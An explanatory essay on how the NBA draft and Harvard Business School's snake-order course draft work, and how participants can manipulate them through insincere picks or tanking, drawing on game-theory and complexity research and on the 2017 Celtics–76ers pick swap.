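# Drafts and Course Allocation: How the NBA and Harvard Business School Systems Work and How They Can Be Gamed

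## How the NBA draft and the Harvard course draft work

A draft is a procedure in which participants take turns receiving one item at a time over several rounds. Sports leagues in North America use drafts to divide the rights to sign new players, and the National Basketball Association (NBA) holds one every June. Harvard Business School (HBS) uses a draft to allocate seats in second-year elective courses. Each summer, a computer goes through students' rankings of the courses and assigns the seats turn by turn. *Axiomatic Characterizations of Draft Rules* (Coreno and Balbuzanov, 2026) lists political posts, divorce settlements and estates among the other things people divide this way.

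Economists use the term "multi-unit assignment" for the problem of distributing indivisible items, without payment, among participants who each want several. HBS does not sell seats in its popular courses, and the NBA does not let teams bid for college players. Coreno and Balbuzanov note that a player new to a league may sign only with the team that drafted him, which prevents bidding wars over the best newcomers. Without prices, HBS and the NBA need another way to decide who gets the most popular items. Some schools have students bid for courses. *Chances Are*, a teaching case for business students, compares the HBS procedure with the bidding system at the Kellogg Graduate School of Management and describes the NBA draft as another option.

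In a draft, participants take turns choosing. The process is easy to follow and looks fair, but participants can game it. A participant may gain by choosing, or ranking first, something other than its real favourite. If the order of turns depends on how participants behave, a participant may also gain by trying to get an earlier turn. Economists call both of these manipulation, but they don't mean cheating by it.

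### The NBA draft

Thirty teams choose players over two rounds, for a total of sixty picks. A pick is a team's turn to choose, though the word is also used loosely for the player chosen. The teams choose live, one at a time, so each knows all the earlier choices when it names a player from those still available. The draft does not take into account where the players want to work.

The picking order is the sequence in which participants choose, and the NBA's order favours teams that have just had a bad season. In 2026, a lottery weighted towards the worst records decided the first four picks, and picks five to fourteen went in order of record, worst first, as ABC30's *2026 NBA draft order* (2026) explains. The stronger teams picked next, also worst record first. The second round followed the records without a lottery. Apart from the lottery's changes to the early picks, this was a linear order,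 meaning one that is the same in every round (A, B, C, then A, B, C).

Teams may also trade their picks, sometimes years ahead. In 2026, the Los Angeles Clippers got the fifth pick from the Indiana Pacers, and Atlanta got the eighth from New Orleans, according to NBC Sports' *2026 NBA Draft Order* (2026). One team can therefore have two picks in a round while another has none.

The draft favours weak teams for commercial as well as sporting reasons. Close contests draw spectators, so a league in which the same few teams always win may lose money for everyone, including the winners. Coreno and Balbuzanov write that league officials and owners see the draft as central to competitive balance, and they cite research on American football that links earlier picks to better results in the following seasons.

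The NBA has changed its draft format many times. According to Sports Illustrated's *How Many Rounds Are in the NBA Draft*, a team in the early years could give up its first-round pick to claim a local star. That practice ended in 1965, and last-place finishers then tossed a coin for the first pick until the league introduced its lottery in 1985. The draft had ten rounds in the coin-toss years, later seven, and eventually two.

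Another change takes effect in 2027, under a plan the league's Board of Governors approved in May 2026 to discourage teams from losing on purpose. Hoops Rumors' *NBA's Board of Governors Approves 3-2-1 Lottery Reform Plan* (2026) reports that the lottery will cover sixteen teams, its odds will no longer favour the three worst, and the first sixteen picks of the second round will reverse the order of the first sixteen picks of the first. The team that picks first will therefore pick again at 46, and the team that picks sixteenth will pick again at 31, according to theScore. The other fourteen teams will still pick in order of their records, so the team with the 17th pick will also have the 47th, according to SportsEthos.

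A snake order reverses after each round (A, B, C, then C, B, A). The NBA will use a hybrid for the 2027 to 2029 drafts, with a snake order for the first sixteen places and a linear order for the rest. After that, the league can drop or revise the plan. The reversal probably offsets only a small part of the advantage of choosing early, because the first and sixteenth players in a draft usually differ far more in promise than the 31st and 46th.

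### The Harvard draft

HBS has used a snake order since the mid-1990s to give about 900 students about 9,000 course seats each year. The fullest account is *The Multi-unit Assignment Problem* (Budish and Cantillon, 2010), which draws on the school's records for the academic year 2005–06. Students then took ten electives each, five per semester, and the school allocated both semesters together. The July catalogue offered 67 courses and 22 half-courses, with room for 12 to 404 students in each and 10,898 seats in all. The draft gave 9,269 of those seats to 916 students, so HBS had enough seats overall but too few in particular courses.

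In early May the school invited students to name their five favourite courses in a voluntary poll, and used the results to adjust some course sizes. In mid-May every student had to take part in a trial run. The school then published each course's enrolment in the trial, how oversubscribed the full courses were, and the ten courses that students had most often put first. It did not tell students which seats they would have received. In July students submitted their ranking lists for the actual draft. A ranking list is the ordered list of courses from which the computer makes a student's choices. In 2005 it could hold up to thirty courses, and the average July list held about twenty-two.

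Once the lists were in, the computer put the students in random order. It followed that order in odd-numbered rounds and reversed it in even-numbered rounds. At each turn, it gave the student the highest-ranked course on their list that they did not already hold and that still had a seat. After the tenth round, students could give courses back and request others in a stage called add/drop. The computer cycled through these requests in a new random order and granted one only if the course had a free seat. It did not arrange swaps, so two students who each wanted a course the other held could both be refused.

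A small invented case shows the main stage at work. Three students, Ana, Ben and Chloe, are to receive two courses each. Venture Capital has one seat, Negotiation two, History one, and Tax and Marketing have plenty. The students submit these lists:

- Ana: Venture Capital, Negotiation, History, Tax, Marketing
- Ben: Negotiation, Venture Capital, History, Tax, Marketing
- Chloe: History, Negotiation, Venture Capital, Tax, Marketing

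Ana is drawn first, Ben second and Chloe third. In round one, each gets the top course on their own list. Chloe goes first in round two and takes the last seat in Negotiation. Ben already has Negotiation, and Venture Capital and History are full, so the computer moves down his list to Tax. Ana also gets Tax because Negotiation and History are full.

The rule has stayed the same through several changes to the paperwork around it. *EC Course Selection Starts Soon*, a guide in the school's student newspaper, The Harbus, said only that a computer with "a complex logic" would assign students ten courses from lists of up to thirty. In 2013 HBS introduced a web planner to replace the browser tabs and spreadsheets students had been using, but they still finished by sending the registrar a priority list, according to The Harbus' *New Tool Streamlines EC Course Selection Process*.

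Ten years later, HBS was still using a snake draft. Finnegan (2023), in *Landing Your Dream EC Schedule*, quotes a member of the registrar's team who calls the process "a lottery that uses a snake draft". Finnegan's appears to be the latest public account of the placement rule. By then the school was recommending that students rank forty courses. It collected a first set of rankings in April, shared the resulting demand figures, let students revise their lists, and announced placements in mid-August, before two rounds of add/drop. HBS now counts electives in credits. The Class of 2026 needs thirty, according to Harvard Business School's *Degree Requirements*, and the school's 2025–26 catalogue gives most full courses three credits and shorter ones one and a half, so the total is still ten full courses.

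Budish and Cantillon (2012), in *The Multi-unit Assignment Problem*, the published version of their study, conclude that students can and do manipulate the draft. Finnegan is therefore wrong to write that there is no way to game the system. Some students had evidently worked out long before that it could be gamed, since an older guide, The Harbus' *EC Course Selection Starts Now*, passes on anonymous advice to "estimate demand to maximize your top five".

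### How drafts differ

The choice between a linear and a snake order matters more as the number of participants grows. Suppose 900 students draw lots. Under a linear order, the luckiest student chooses 1st, 901st and 1,801st, and the unluckiest chooses 900th, 1,800th and 2,700th, always 899 places behind. Under a snake order, the luckiest student chooses 1st and 1,800th, and the unluckiest chooses 900th and 901st. Everyone's first two positions add up to 1,801. An early first turn still helps, because the most popular courses may fill in round one, but no student chooses before another in every round. Budish and Cantillon count this among the features that make the HBS draft procedurally fair.

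HBS also has no reason to favor one student over another, so it sets the order randomly. The NBA wants to help weaker teams, so it sets the order mainly by past performance. A linear order suits that aim because a snake order would offset some of this help by letting stronger teams pick earlier in the second round.

An NBA team at its second turn knows which players have been picked and can change its plans. A Harvard student has to submit a whole list of courses before the lottery, with only the published demand figures as a guide to which courses will fill. Only one team can get a given player, but a course may have seats for hundreds of students. One student's list therefore has almost no effect on when a course fills up, and the student can largely take the demand for courses as given.

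Finally, under a serial dictatorship, each participant takes a whole bundle in a single turn instead of returning for one item at a time. Economists call the rule a random serial dictatorship when a lottery decides the order. Coreno and Balbuzanov illustrate serial dictatorship with the 2003 NBA draft, which included LeBron James, Chris Bosh and Dwyane Wade. Cleveland, the worst team of the previous season, chose first and took James. Under a serial dictatorship, it could have taken more than one of the three in that turn.

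The three invented students would fare as follows under each arrangement, with the same lists and the same lot:

| Rule | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snake draft | Venture Capital, Tax | Negotiation, Tax | History, Negotiation |
| Linear draft | Venture Capital, Negotiation | Negotiation, Tax | History, Tax |
| Serial dictatorship | Venture Capital, Negotiation | Negotiation, History | Tax, Marketing |

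In both drafts Chloe gets her favourite course. Under the serial dictatorship she loses it to Ben, for whom it was a third choice.

### Sincere choices and preferences over bundles

A choice is sincere if the participant takes, or ranks first, the available item it likes best, and insincere otherwise. For example, a team that rates a centre highest among the remaining players chooses sincerely if it picks him, and insincerely if it picks a guard instead because it expects the centre to still be available at its next turn.

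A rule is strategy-proof if no participant can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others do. A draft in which each participant receives only one item is strategy-proof.

Consider a participant whose turn comes fifth. The first four participants' choices or lists determine which four items are gone, and the fifth participant cannot change that. Because the participant will get exactly one of the remaining items and has no later turn to prepare for, no choice is better than their favourite among them. The same holds for a ranking list. The participant does not know in advance which items will be left, but a true list gets them their favourite of whatever is left. A false list cannot do better, even if the participant knows everyone else's list.

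The argument no longer holds when participants have a second turn. The first choice still cannot affect what was available at the first turn, but it can affect what the participant holds after the second. An item passed over at the first turn may still be available at the next, so the fifth participant has to consider the whole sequence of choices, and the best sequence may not begin with their favourite item. Serial dictatorship avoids this problem because each participant again has only one turn. The argument for single items also applies to bundles, so the rule is strategy-proof, though it may treat people like Chloe harshly.

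All this assumes that participants can compare bundles, but a ranking of individual items does not show how they compare them. Thirty courses can make up about thirty million different schedules of ten, far too many for a school to ask students to rank. Theorists therefore assume that preferences are responsive, meaning that swapping one item in a bundle for a better-liked item always improves the bundle. For example, if Ana likes Negotiation better than Tax, she must also like Venture Capital with Negotiation better than Venture Capital with Tax.

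Responsiveness leaves many comparisons open, such as whether Ana would rather have her first and fourth choices or her second and third. Additive preferences, a special case of responsive preferences, settle such comparisons by giving each item a numerical value and valuing a bundle at the sum of its items' values. If Ana values her top four courses at 10, 7, 6 and 2, the first and fourth are worth 12 together and the second and third are worth 13, so she prefers the second and third. If she valued her first choice at 15 instead, the first and fourth would be worth 17 and she would prefer them, although her ranking of single courses would be the same. Two students can therefore submit identical lists and still disagree about which gambles are worth taking.

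Both assumptions rule out cases where items matter mainly in combination. Coreno and Balbuzanov give the example of a football team that wants a certain quarterback only if it can also get a certain receiver. Real participants surely think this way at times, and most of the second-year students Finnegan polled thought it useful to consider how courses fit together. The assumptions are therefore simplifications, and they are probably safer for a student choosing among loosely related electives than for a team that already has two good centres.

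### Misreporting and manipulating the order

Strategy-proofness concerns only what participants do once the order is set, or once they have submitted their lists to a lottery they cannot influence. It does not cover attempts to change the order, such as tanking, which means losing games or fielding a weaker team in order to choose earlier in the next draft. A team that tanks may still choose sincerely on draft night.

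A rule can be open to one form of manipulation but not the other. If the NBA draft had only one round and gave every team exactly one pick, no team would have reason to pass over its favourite player, but a bad record would still bring an earlier pick, so teams would still be tempted to lose. HBS students can't improve their random numbers, but because each needs ten courses, a student may well gain by moving some of them up or down the list. The two-round NBA draft is in principle open to both forms of manipulation.

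The downsides of gaming each system also differ. A student who ranks courses strategically risks losing a seat that an honest list would have secured, and the risk depends on how well the student has judged demand. A team that tanks gives up wins before it knows where the lottery will place it. Trading for a better pick also changes a team's place in the order, but the league openly permits it and the other team has agreed to the terms.

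## When it pays to pass over your favourite in a live draft

A team can gain by passing over its favourite player if he will still be available at its next turn. It can then spend the present turn on someone who would otherwise be gone. Two teams and four players are enough to show this. Aziz, Bouveret and Lang, in *Manipulating Sequential Allocation*, use the following case, with letters in place of numbers:

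- Team A ranks the players 1, 2, 3, 4.
- Team B ranks them 2, 3, 4, 1.

Suppose teams A and B choose in the order A, B, A, B. A ranks the players 1, 2, 3, 4, and B ranks them 2, 3, 4, 1. If both choose sincerely, A takes 1, B takes 2, A takes 3 and B gets 4. But B ranks player 1 last, so A can wait until its second pick to take that player. If A takes 2 first, B takes 3, A takes 1 and B again gets 4. A now has 1 and 2 instead of 1 and 3, which is better under any responsive preferences, however much A prefers one player to another.

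A gains more from passing over its favourite in the snake order A, B, B, A. Because B chooses twice before A's second turn, sincere choices leave A with its favourite and least favourite players. If A takes 2 first, it again ends up with 1 and 2. In the order A, A, B, B, which is a serial dictatorship, A gets 1 and 2 by choosing sincerely, so it has nothing to gain.

| Picking order | A, all sincere | B, all sincere | A, taking 2 first | B, if A takes 2 first |
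|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, A, B | 1 and 3 | 2 and 4 | 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 |
| A, B, B, A | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 |
| A, A, B, B | 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 | 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 |

A snake order is meant to compensate whoever chooses late. Here it does so only if A picks sincerely. If A takes 2 first, B gets 3 and 4 in every order, the same result as if A had made both its picks first.

B might threaten to spite A by taking player 1 if A takes player 2. But if the picking order is A, B, A, B, carrying out the threat would leave B worse off, with players 1 and 4 instead of 3 and 4, so A has no reason to believe it.

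This depends on the two teams having different tastes. Coreno and Balbuzanov point out that no team can profit from misreporting its preferences when all teams share the same ranking. If B also ranked player 1 first, A could not leave him for later.

### Working backwards from the last choice

In the example, A was strategic and B took its favourite each time. Kohler and Chandrasekaran (1971), in *A Class of Sequential Games*, studied two players who take turns choosing objects, and mentioned the professional football draft as an application. They showed how to work out what happens when both teams are strategic and each knows the other's ranking.

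The method starts with the last choice. The team that chooses last gets the player the other team ranks lowest. The team that chooses just before it gets whichever remaining player the other team ranks lowest, and so on back to the first choice.

*How to make the most of a shared meal* (Levine and Stange, 2011) explains the reasoning with two friends eating from one plate. Your companion will not touch her least favourite morsel while anything else is left, so unless this is your last mouthful, you can leave that morsel for later, even if you love it. You can both work this out, so you both know what the last mouthful will be. You can then set it aside and apply the same reasoning to the rest.

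Kohler and Chandrasekaran dealt with strict alternation. The method also works for any other picking order with two teams, as Kalinowski, Narodytska and Walsh (2013) report in *A Social Welfare Optimal Sequential Allocation Procedure*. Applied to the four players, it gives these results, reading from the top down:

| Turn | A, B, A, B | A, B, B, A | A, A, B, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | B gets 4 | A gets 1 | B gets 4 |
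| Third | A gets 1 | B gets 4 | B gets 3 |
| Second | B gets 3 | B gets 3 | A gets 1 |
| First | A gets 2 | A gets 2 | A gets 2 |

In the first column, B has the last turn and A ranks 4 lowest, so B gets 4. B ranks 1 lowest of the remaining players, so A gets 1 at the third turn. A ranks 3 below 2, so B gets 3 at the second turn, and A gets 2 at the first. A gets 1 and 2 in all three orders, so B cannot protect itself by picking strategically too.

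Game theorists call such a pair of strategies a subgame perfect equilibrium, which means that neither team can do better by changing its own strategy at any point in the draft, even after one of them has made a mistake. Levine and Stange prove this for teams that alternate turns. The total value a team places on all the players is fixed, so the team can do better only if its rival ends up with players the team values less. They show that if a team departs from the method at its first turn, the rival gets players the team values at least as much as those the rival would otherwise have got, so the team does no better.

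A draft of fourteen players can unfold in about 87 billion ways, but the method uses only the two rankings. People still make mistakes when they apply it by hand. In *Using Graphs to Analyze Sports Drafts*, Dawson (1999) admits solving a two-team example incorrectly in an earlier manuscript, and the referee who caught the mistake sent back a solution that was also wrong.

### How three teams can all lose

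With three teams, strategic choices can leave everyone worse off than sincere ones. Steven Brams and Philip Straffin showed this in 1979 in *Prisoners' Dilemma and Professional Sports Drafts*, and Austin (2015), in *Optimal Drafting in Professional Sports*, goes through their example. Three teams choose two players each, in the order A, B, C, A, B, C:

- Team A ranks the players 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6.
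- Team B ranks them 5, 6, 2, 1, 4, 3.
- Team C ranks them 3, 6, 5, 4, 1, 2.

If all three pick sincerely, A and B each get their two favourites, while C gets its first and fourth choices. C can do better by taking player 6 first and coming back for player 3, because neither rival is about to take 3. B then misses out on 6 and ends up with its first and fifth choices.

B can anticipate this and take 2 at its first turn instead of 5. C then has to take 3 immediately, because otherwise A would take him next. B still gets 5 in the second round, and C gets 6. A now does worse, because B has taken A's second choice and A is left with 1 and 4. But A moves first and can take 3 at the start. Player 1 is still available at A's second turn, so A gets 1 and 3.

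| Line of play | Players in the order chosen | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three are sincere | 1, 5, 3, 2, 6, 4 | 1 and 2 | 5 and 6 | 3 and 4 |
| C takes 6 first | 1, 5, 6, 2, 4, 3 | 1 and 2 | 5 and 4 | 6 and 3 |
| B takes 2 first | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 5 | 3 and 6 |
| A takes 3 first | 3, 5, 6, 1, 2, 4 | 3 and 1 | 5 and 2 | 6 and 4 |

The last line shows the outcome when every team looks ahead. Compared with the first line, A gets player 3 instead of 2, B gets 2 instead of 6, and C gets 6 instead of 3, so all three are worse off. Oddly, only A makes an insincere choice in the last line, because taking player 1 would prompt B to take player 2.

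Brams and Straffin compared this to the prisoners' dilemma, in which each of two suspects serves less time by confessing, whatever the other does, but both serve less if both stay silent than if both confess. The comparison is loose, since a draft produces this kind of outcome only for some sets of rankings.

Two teams that follow the Kohler–Chandrasekaran method cannot end up in this position. If some other division suited both better, B would hold a player X and A a player Y such that A prefers X to Y and B prefers Y to X. The method gives B the player A likes least among those left, so Y must have been crossed off before X. It likewise gives A the player B likes least among those left, so X must have been crossed off before Y, which is a contradiction.

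If every team chooses sincerely, the problem does not arise, however many teams there are. Suppose the players were divided differently, and consider the first player chosen in the sincere draft who would now go to another team. The team that loses him preferred him to everyone else still available, so it cannot get anyone as good in return and will object to the change. This argument, like the previous one, relies on comparing bundles player by player. Depending on how much it values each player, a team might still gladly trade its first and fourth choices for its second and third.

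Austin describes two ways out of the three-team trap. The teams can trade after the draft, with A sending player 3 to C, C sending player 6 to B, and B sending player 2 to A, which restores the sincere result. The league could also change the order to B, C, A. Strategic and sincere choices then lead to the same result, and A gets players 1 and 2. A is better off choosing third than first, which would never happen if everyone chose sincerely.

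The trap also depends on the teams choosing live. According to *Equilibria in Sequential Allocation* (Aziz, Goldberg and Walsh, 2017), if they submitted rankings in advance, as HBS students do, at least one equilibrium would always give the same result as sincere picking. Such a draft can have other equilibria, so participants might not settle on that one.

Live drafts with three strategic teams can be unfair as well as wasteful. *Equilibria of Round-Robin* (Goldberg, Hollender and Tyrovolas, 2026) gives an example with nine players and only one equilibrium result. In that result, the team choosing third values its own three players at 26 and the first team's three at 41. It would envy the first team even if the best of those three were removed, because it values the other two at 27. When all teams choose sincerely, removing the first player a rival chose is always enough to end any envy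 of that rival.

### What a team has to know

A can gain in the four-player example without knowing B's full ranking. It needs to know only that B will not pick player 1 before A's next turn. If A is wrong about this, it loses player 1.

Suppose teams A and B draft four players in the order A, B, A, B. A values players 1 to 4 at 10, 7, 6 and 2, and values a pair of players at the sum of their values. It thinks B's ranking is 2, 3, 4, 1 but fears it may be 2, 1, 3, 4. If A always picks its favourite available player, it gets players 1 and 3, worth 16, under either ranking. If A takes player 2 first, it gets player 1 as well if B leaves him, for a total of 17. If B takes player 1, A gets players 2 and 3, worth 13. Passing over player 1 therefore risks 3 to gain 1, so A should do it only if it is more than 75 per cent sure that B's ranking is 2, 3, 4, 1.

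In the snake order, choosing sincerely is worth 12 to A. Taking 2 first is worth 17 if A is right and 9 if A is wrong, so it is better on average if A is more than 37.5 per cent sure. With these numbers, the snake order makes the gamble much more attractive. A team that judges each choice by its worst possible outcome would still choose sincerely, which matters later for whether a draft can be made strategy-proof.

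The more teams there are in a draft, the more a team needs to know about the others' preferences before it passes over its favourite. An NBA team that picks tenth in a linear order of thirty has to wait through 29 other picks before its next turn, and any of those teams might want the player it passed over. Studies of manipulation usually assume that the manipulator already has the information it needs. Aziz, Bouveret and Lang assume that it knows every other participant's ranking, and that the others always take their highest-ranked player still available. They describe full knowledge as a worst-case assumption, in the sense that it gives the manipulator every advantage.

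Bouveret and Lang, in *Manipulating picking sequences*, discuss cases that the second assumption leaves out. For example, a rival that wants players 1 and 2 only as a pair might take 1 while both are available but ignore him once 2 is gone, so no fixed ranking describes its choices.

When the other teams are strategic too, a draft can have more than one equilibrium result, even if everyone has complete knowledge. Goldberg and colleagues construct an example with six players and three teams that has two. The first team gets the same two players in both, so it doesn't matter to that team which one it picks first. But its first pick decides whether the third team gets its favourite player or its second choice, so the third team would have good reason to pay the first to make the pick that helps it.

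### How hard it is to find the best manipulation

Even a team that knows all the rankings and has sincere rivals still has to find its best sequence of choices. Some computer scientists have hoped that this would be too difficult, and that participants would therefore be honest.

With one rival, a team can easily work out the best set of players it can get. Bouveret and Lang first test whether the team can get a particular set. The team should take the players in the order the rival ranks them, so that it takes the player most at risk first. The set is within reach if the rival never takes one of them before the team does. To find the best set, the team goes down its own ranking from the top and adds each player if the larger set is still within reach.

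In one of their examples, two teams take turns choosing from twelve players, and A picks first. A's order of preference is 1 to 12, and B's is 3, 2, 6, 5, 4, 10, 8, 11, 1, 9, 7, 12. If both teams always take their favourite remaining player, A gets 1, 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9. With the method, A gets 5 instead of 9 by picking in the order 2, 5, 4, 8, 1, 7. A can leave its favourite until its fifth turn because B ranks him ninth. As long as A's preferences are additive, the best set depends only on the rankings, so A does not have to put a number on how much it likes each player.

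Bouveret and Lang thought the method would extend to any number of rivals, but *Complexity of Manipulating Sequential Allocation* (Aziz, Bouveret, Lang and colleagues, 2017) showed that it does not. In the counterexample, three teams pick in the order 1, 2, 3, 1. Teams 1 and 3 rank four players a, b, c, d, and team 2 ranks them c, d, a, b. If team 1 always picks its favourite remaining player, it gets a and d. If it takes c first, team 2 takes d, team 3 takes a, and team 1 ends up with b and c.

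Whether b and c are better than a and d depends on how much team 1 values each player. If it values a, b, c and d at 5, 4, 3 and 1, b and c are worth 7 together, while a and d are worth 6. If the values are 4, 3, 2 and 1, both pairs are worth 5. If they are 10, 4, 3 and 1, a and d are worth more, so team 1 should pick sincerely. With two or more rivals, a team may not be able to find the best manipulation from rankings alone.

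The general problem has been proved NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the number of teams and players grows, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The proof turns a well-known logic puzzle into a draft. The puzzle is to label statements true or false so that every condition on a list is met. In the draft, the manipulator's early picks stand for those labels and affect what its rivals want later. If a condition fails, three rivals take all the players attached to it. If the condition is met, at least one of those rivals is still taking other players, and the manipulator gets a player it badly wants. The manipulator can reach a certain total value only if the puzzle has a solution. Even finding out whether any false ranking would beat the true one is NP-hard.

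The difficulty depends on how the team compares bundles:

| The manipulator's preferences | Finding the best manipulation |
|---|---|
| Additive, with one rival | Easy |
| Each player is worth more than all lower-ranked players together | Easy |
| Every player is simply acceptable or not | Easy |
| Additive, with any number of rivals | NP-hard |
| Some players matter only in combination, even with one rival | NP-hard |

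Aziz and colleagues also found a useful exception. However many sincere rivals it faces, a team can quickly find a manipulation that would improve its bundle under all responsive preferences, if one exists. These gains are the safest because they do not depend on exactly how much more the team values one player than another.

Working out what happens when every team is strategic is harder still. Kalinowski, Narodytska and Walsh note that finding the equilibrium is PSPACE-hard when the number of teams can grow without limit. PSPACE-hard is thought to imply greater difficulty than NP-hard does. Goldberg and colleagues show that the problem is PSPACE-hard with only two teams if one of them has diminishing returns, as when a second centre adds less than the first. They also show that it is NP-hard with eleven teams if each team assigns every player to the position where he is most useful. For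 a fixed number of three or more teams with additive preferences, the question was still open in September 2026.

### Whether the difficulty protects a draft

These results show that some drafts are very hard to manipulate perfectly, but a typical draft may not be, and the NBA's is small in the way that matters most for this difficulty.

*Algorithms for Manipulating Sequential Allocation* (Xiao and Ling, 2019) gives a method for manipulating a draft with any fixed number of teams, but its running time rises steeply with that number. For thirty teams and sixty players, the upper limit is about 5 × 10^60 steps, so the draft looks very well protected against manipulation.

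A team with only two picks can avoid the calculation. Flammini and Gilbert (2019), in *Parameterized Complexity of Manipulating Sequential Allocation*, point out that a manipulator can test each possible bundle to see whether it can get it. Sixty players make only 1,770 pairs, which a laptop could check almost instantly. The test does not depend on the team's preferences, so it also works for a team that wants two players only together. With ten picks, there are about 75 billion bundles, so this method is much less useful in a long draft.

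Flammini and Gilbert also show that the problem is easier when the other teams' rankings are similar, as they often are in practice, because the manipulator can treat its rivals almost as a single opponent. The manipulator still has an incentive to manipulate as long as its own ranking differs from theirs. A team that loves a player the rest of the league ranks low is in the same position as team A in the first example.

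A team can gain from a manipulation without finding the best one, and the single swap in the four-player example can be worked out without a computer. I therefore wouldn't rely much on computational difficulty to protect a two-round draft.

The other teams' private rankings are a better safeguard against gaming the draft, because without knowing them a team can't compute whether a rival will take the player it has passed over.

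The possible gain is also limited. Xiao and Ling prove that, with additive preferences and sincere rivals, a sincere team always gets at least half the value of its best manipulation. Gains can come close to that limit. Suppose a team values three players at 1, 0.99 and 0.01, and its only rival ranks the team's favourite last and the team's second choice first. If the team has the first and third picks, it gets 1.01 by choosing sincerely and 1.99 by taking its second choice first. To gain that much, the team has to like two players almost equally, care little for the third, and be right about its rival.

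## Whether professional teams choose players insincerely

Nobody appears to have tested directly whether NBA teams pass over their favourite player in the hope of taking him later. The closest evidence is about trades of picks, and most of it comes from American football. NBA teams have few good chances to choose insincerely because of the draft's format, and a team that thinks its favourite will still be available later can often do better by trading its pick for a later one.

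### Why NBA teams have little to gain

A team can pass over its favourite player and still get him later only if the other teams like him less, and NBA teams probably don't disagree that much about the best prospects. In *The Loser's Curse*, a study of the National Football League, Massey and Thaler (2013) argue that players differ far more in value than teams differ in their opinions of any one player. They think teams disagree mainly because they need players in different positions. They assert this without measuring it, and it may not hold for basketball.

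Fisher and Montague (2023) make a similar assumption about basketball in *Improving the Aggregation and Evaluation of NBA Mock Drafts*, a paper on published forecasts of the order in which teams will take players. Montague works for an NBA team, the Sacramento Kings. They call it "simplistic but reasonable" to suppose that each team takes the highest-ranked player left on its own list. They then treat the whole draft as one league-wide ranking, because two picks a year show too little of any single team's list. Because they assume that teams choose sincerely, their work cannot show how often teams do so.

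A team also has few chances to gain by choosing insincerely, because it has only two picks, usually about thirty places apart. Suppose it values its favourite at 10, its second choice at 8 and the player it would normally get in the second round at 1. Choosing sincerely brings 11. If it takes its second choice first, it gets 18 if the favourite lasts until its next pick and 9 if he doesn't, so the gamble is better on average if he has more than a 22 per cent chance of lasting. But a player whom one team values this highly will rarely get past 29 other picks. If the second choice is worth only 5, the favourite needs more than a 56 per cent chance. Fisher and Montague note that the gap in talent between one pick and the next tends to be widest at the top of the draft, so a wrong guess does the most harm there.

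### When a delay might pay

Teams do have different needs, though. If only one team wants a particular guard, it may be able to take someone else first.

Trades can also bring a team's turns closer together. Philadelphia went into the 2019 draft with picks 24, 33, 34, 42 and 54, according to FOX 29's *76ers acquire defensive stud Thybulle after draft-pick swap*. If it passed over a player at 24, it could still take him at 33 unless another team chose him with one of the eight picks in between. At 33 and 34 it could have taken two players in either order with the same result.

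A team in this position can use mock drafts to judge which players will still be available later. Fisher and Montague found that several authors' forecasts combined predicted the draft better over time than any one author's. But the forecasts they plot are off by more places late in the draft, so they are least precise for the picks between a late first-round pick and an early second-round one.

Mock drafts are only a substitute for the teams' own rankings. Teams hide their rankings partly because a rival that knew a team's ranking could trade for an earlier pick and take the player that team wants.

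### How Boston traded down for Jayson Tatum

In 2017 Boston had the first pick, the Los Angeles Lakers the second and Philadelphia the third. Three days before the draft, Boston and Philadelphia announced that they had swapped places, with Philadelphia also giving Boston a future first-round pick. Philadelphia then took Markelle Fultz, the Lakers took Lonzo Ball and Boston took Jayson Tatum.

Under the trade described in *Celtics trade the number one pick* (Barkas, 2017), Boston would get the Lakers' 2018 first-round pick, which Philadelphia owned, if it fell between second and fifth. Otherwise Boston would get the better of Sacramento's and Philadelphia's 2019 first-round picks, unless that was the first overall pick, in which case it would get the other. Boston got the 14th pick in 2019 and used it on Romeo Langford, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022).

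Before the draft, Danny Ainge, who ran Boston's basketball operations, said that the player Boston took third would probably be "the same player we would have taken at 1" (6abc, *Celtics, 76ers finalize blockbuster deal to swap top picks*, 2017). After the draft, he said that Boston would have taken Tatum with the first pick, but that it considered the top five or six players very even (CBS Sports, *Celtics GM Danny Ainge on Jayson Tatum*). In a later interview, he said Boston had been "very confident" that Philadelphia would take Fultz and that Ball would go to the Lakers (quoted in NBC Sports Boston, *Danny Ainge*).

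Team A follows the same reasoning in the four-player example when it leaves player 1 until its second turn. But team A uses its early turn to take another player, while Boston traded its early turn away. Boston had to wait through only two picks, and it would have kept the extra pick even if it had lost Tatum. By Ainge's account, Boston also never chose insincerely, since it took its favourite when its turn came.

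A trade of this kind is worthwhile if the extra pick is worth more than the expected loss from missing the favourite. Suppose a team values its favourite at 10, his likely replacement at 9 and the extra pick at 3. Even if it were certain to lose the favourite, it would end up with 12 instead of 10. If the replacement were worth only 5, the trade would be worthwhile as long as the chance of losing the favourite was below 60 per cent. If Boston really thought the top players were very even, it risked little by trading.

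The terms of the trade are well documented, but the evidence for Boston's ranking is Ainge's own account. He had reason to reassure fans who were wary of the trade, and later to praise the player he had chosen. NBC Sports' *Danny Ainge* suggests that Boston would have taken Fultz if it had kept the first pick. Tatum has said that Boston was always going to pick him first, but the Inquirer reports that he also remembered a Boston scout telling him it would not.

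### What it is worth to hide a ranking

If Ainge's account is right, the trade did not change where any of the three players went. Without it, Boston would have taken Tatum first, the Lakers would have taken Ball, and Philadelphia would have got Fultz with the third pick, without giving up another first-round pick to be certain of him.

In NBC Sports' *Jayson Tatum*, Tatum explains that Philadelphia thought Boston was going to take Fultz. If Philadelphia had known that Boston wouldn't, it would have had less reason to trade for the first pick. It might still have worried that another team would trade for the pick and take Fultz, since Ainge said Philadelphia's offer was the best of those Boston received.

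Two years later Philadelphia seems to have given up an extra pick because its preference was too well known. It had the 24th pick and wanted Matisse Thybulle, a defensive specialist from the University of Washington. Boston took him with the 20th pick and traded him to Philadelphia for the 24th and 33rd. Audacy's *Did the Celtics fleece the Sixers again?* cites a report by ESPN's Jonathan Givony that Boston knew of Philadelphia's interest and took advantage of it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) also gives an account more favorable to Philadelphia, in which the team feared losing Thybulle before its turn and approached Boston itself.

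PhillyVoice compares what Philadelphia gave up with a trade made minutes later, in which Memphis and Oklahoma City swapped picks 21 and 23 and the team moving up also gave up a second-round pick in 2024. The comparison suggests Philadelphia gave up too much, although it moved up four places rather than two.

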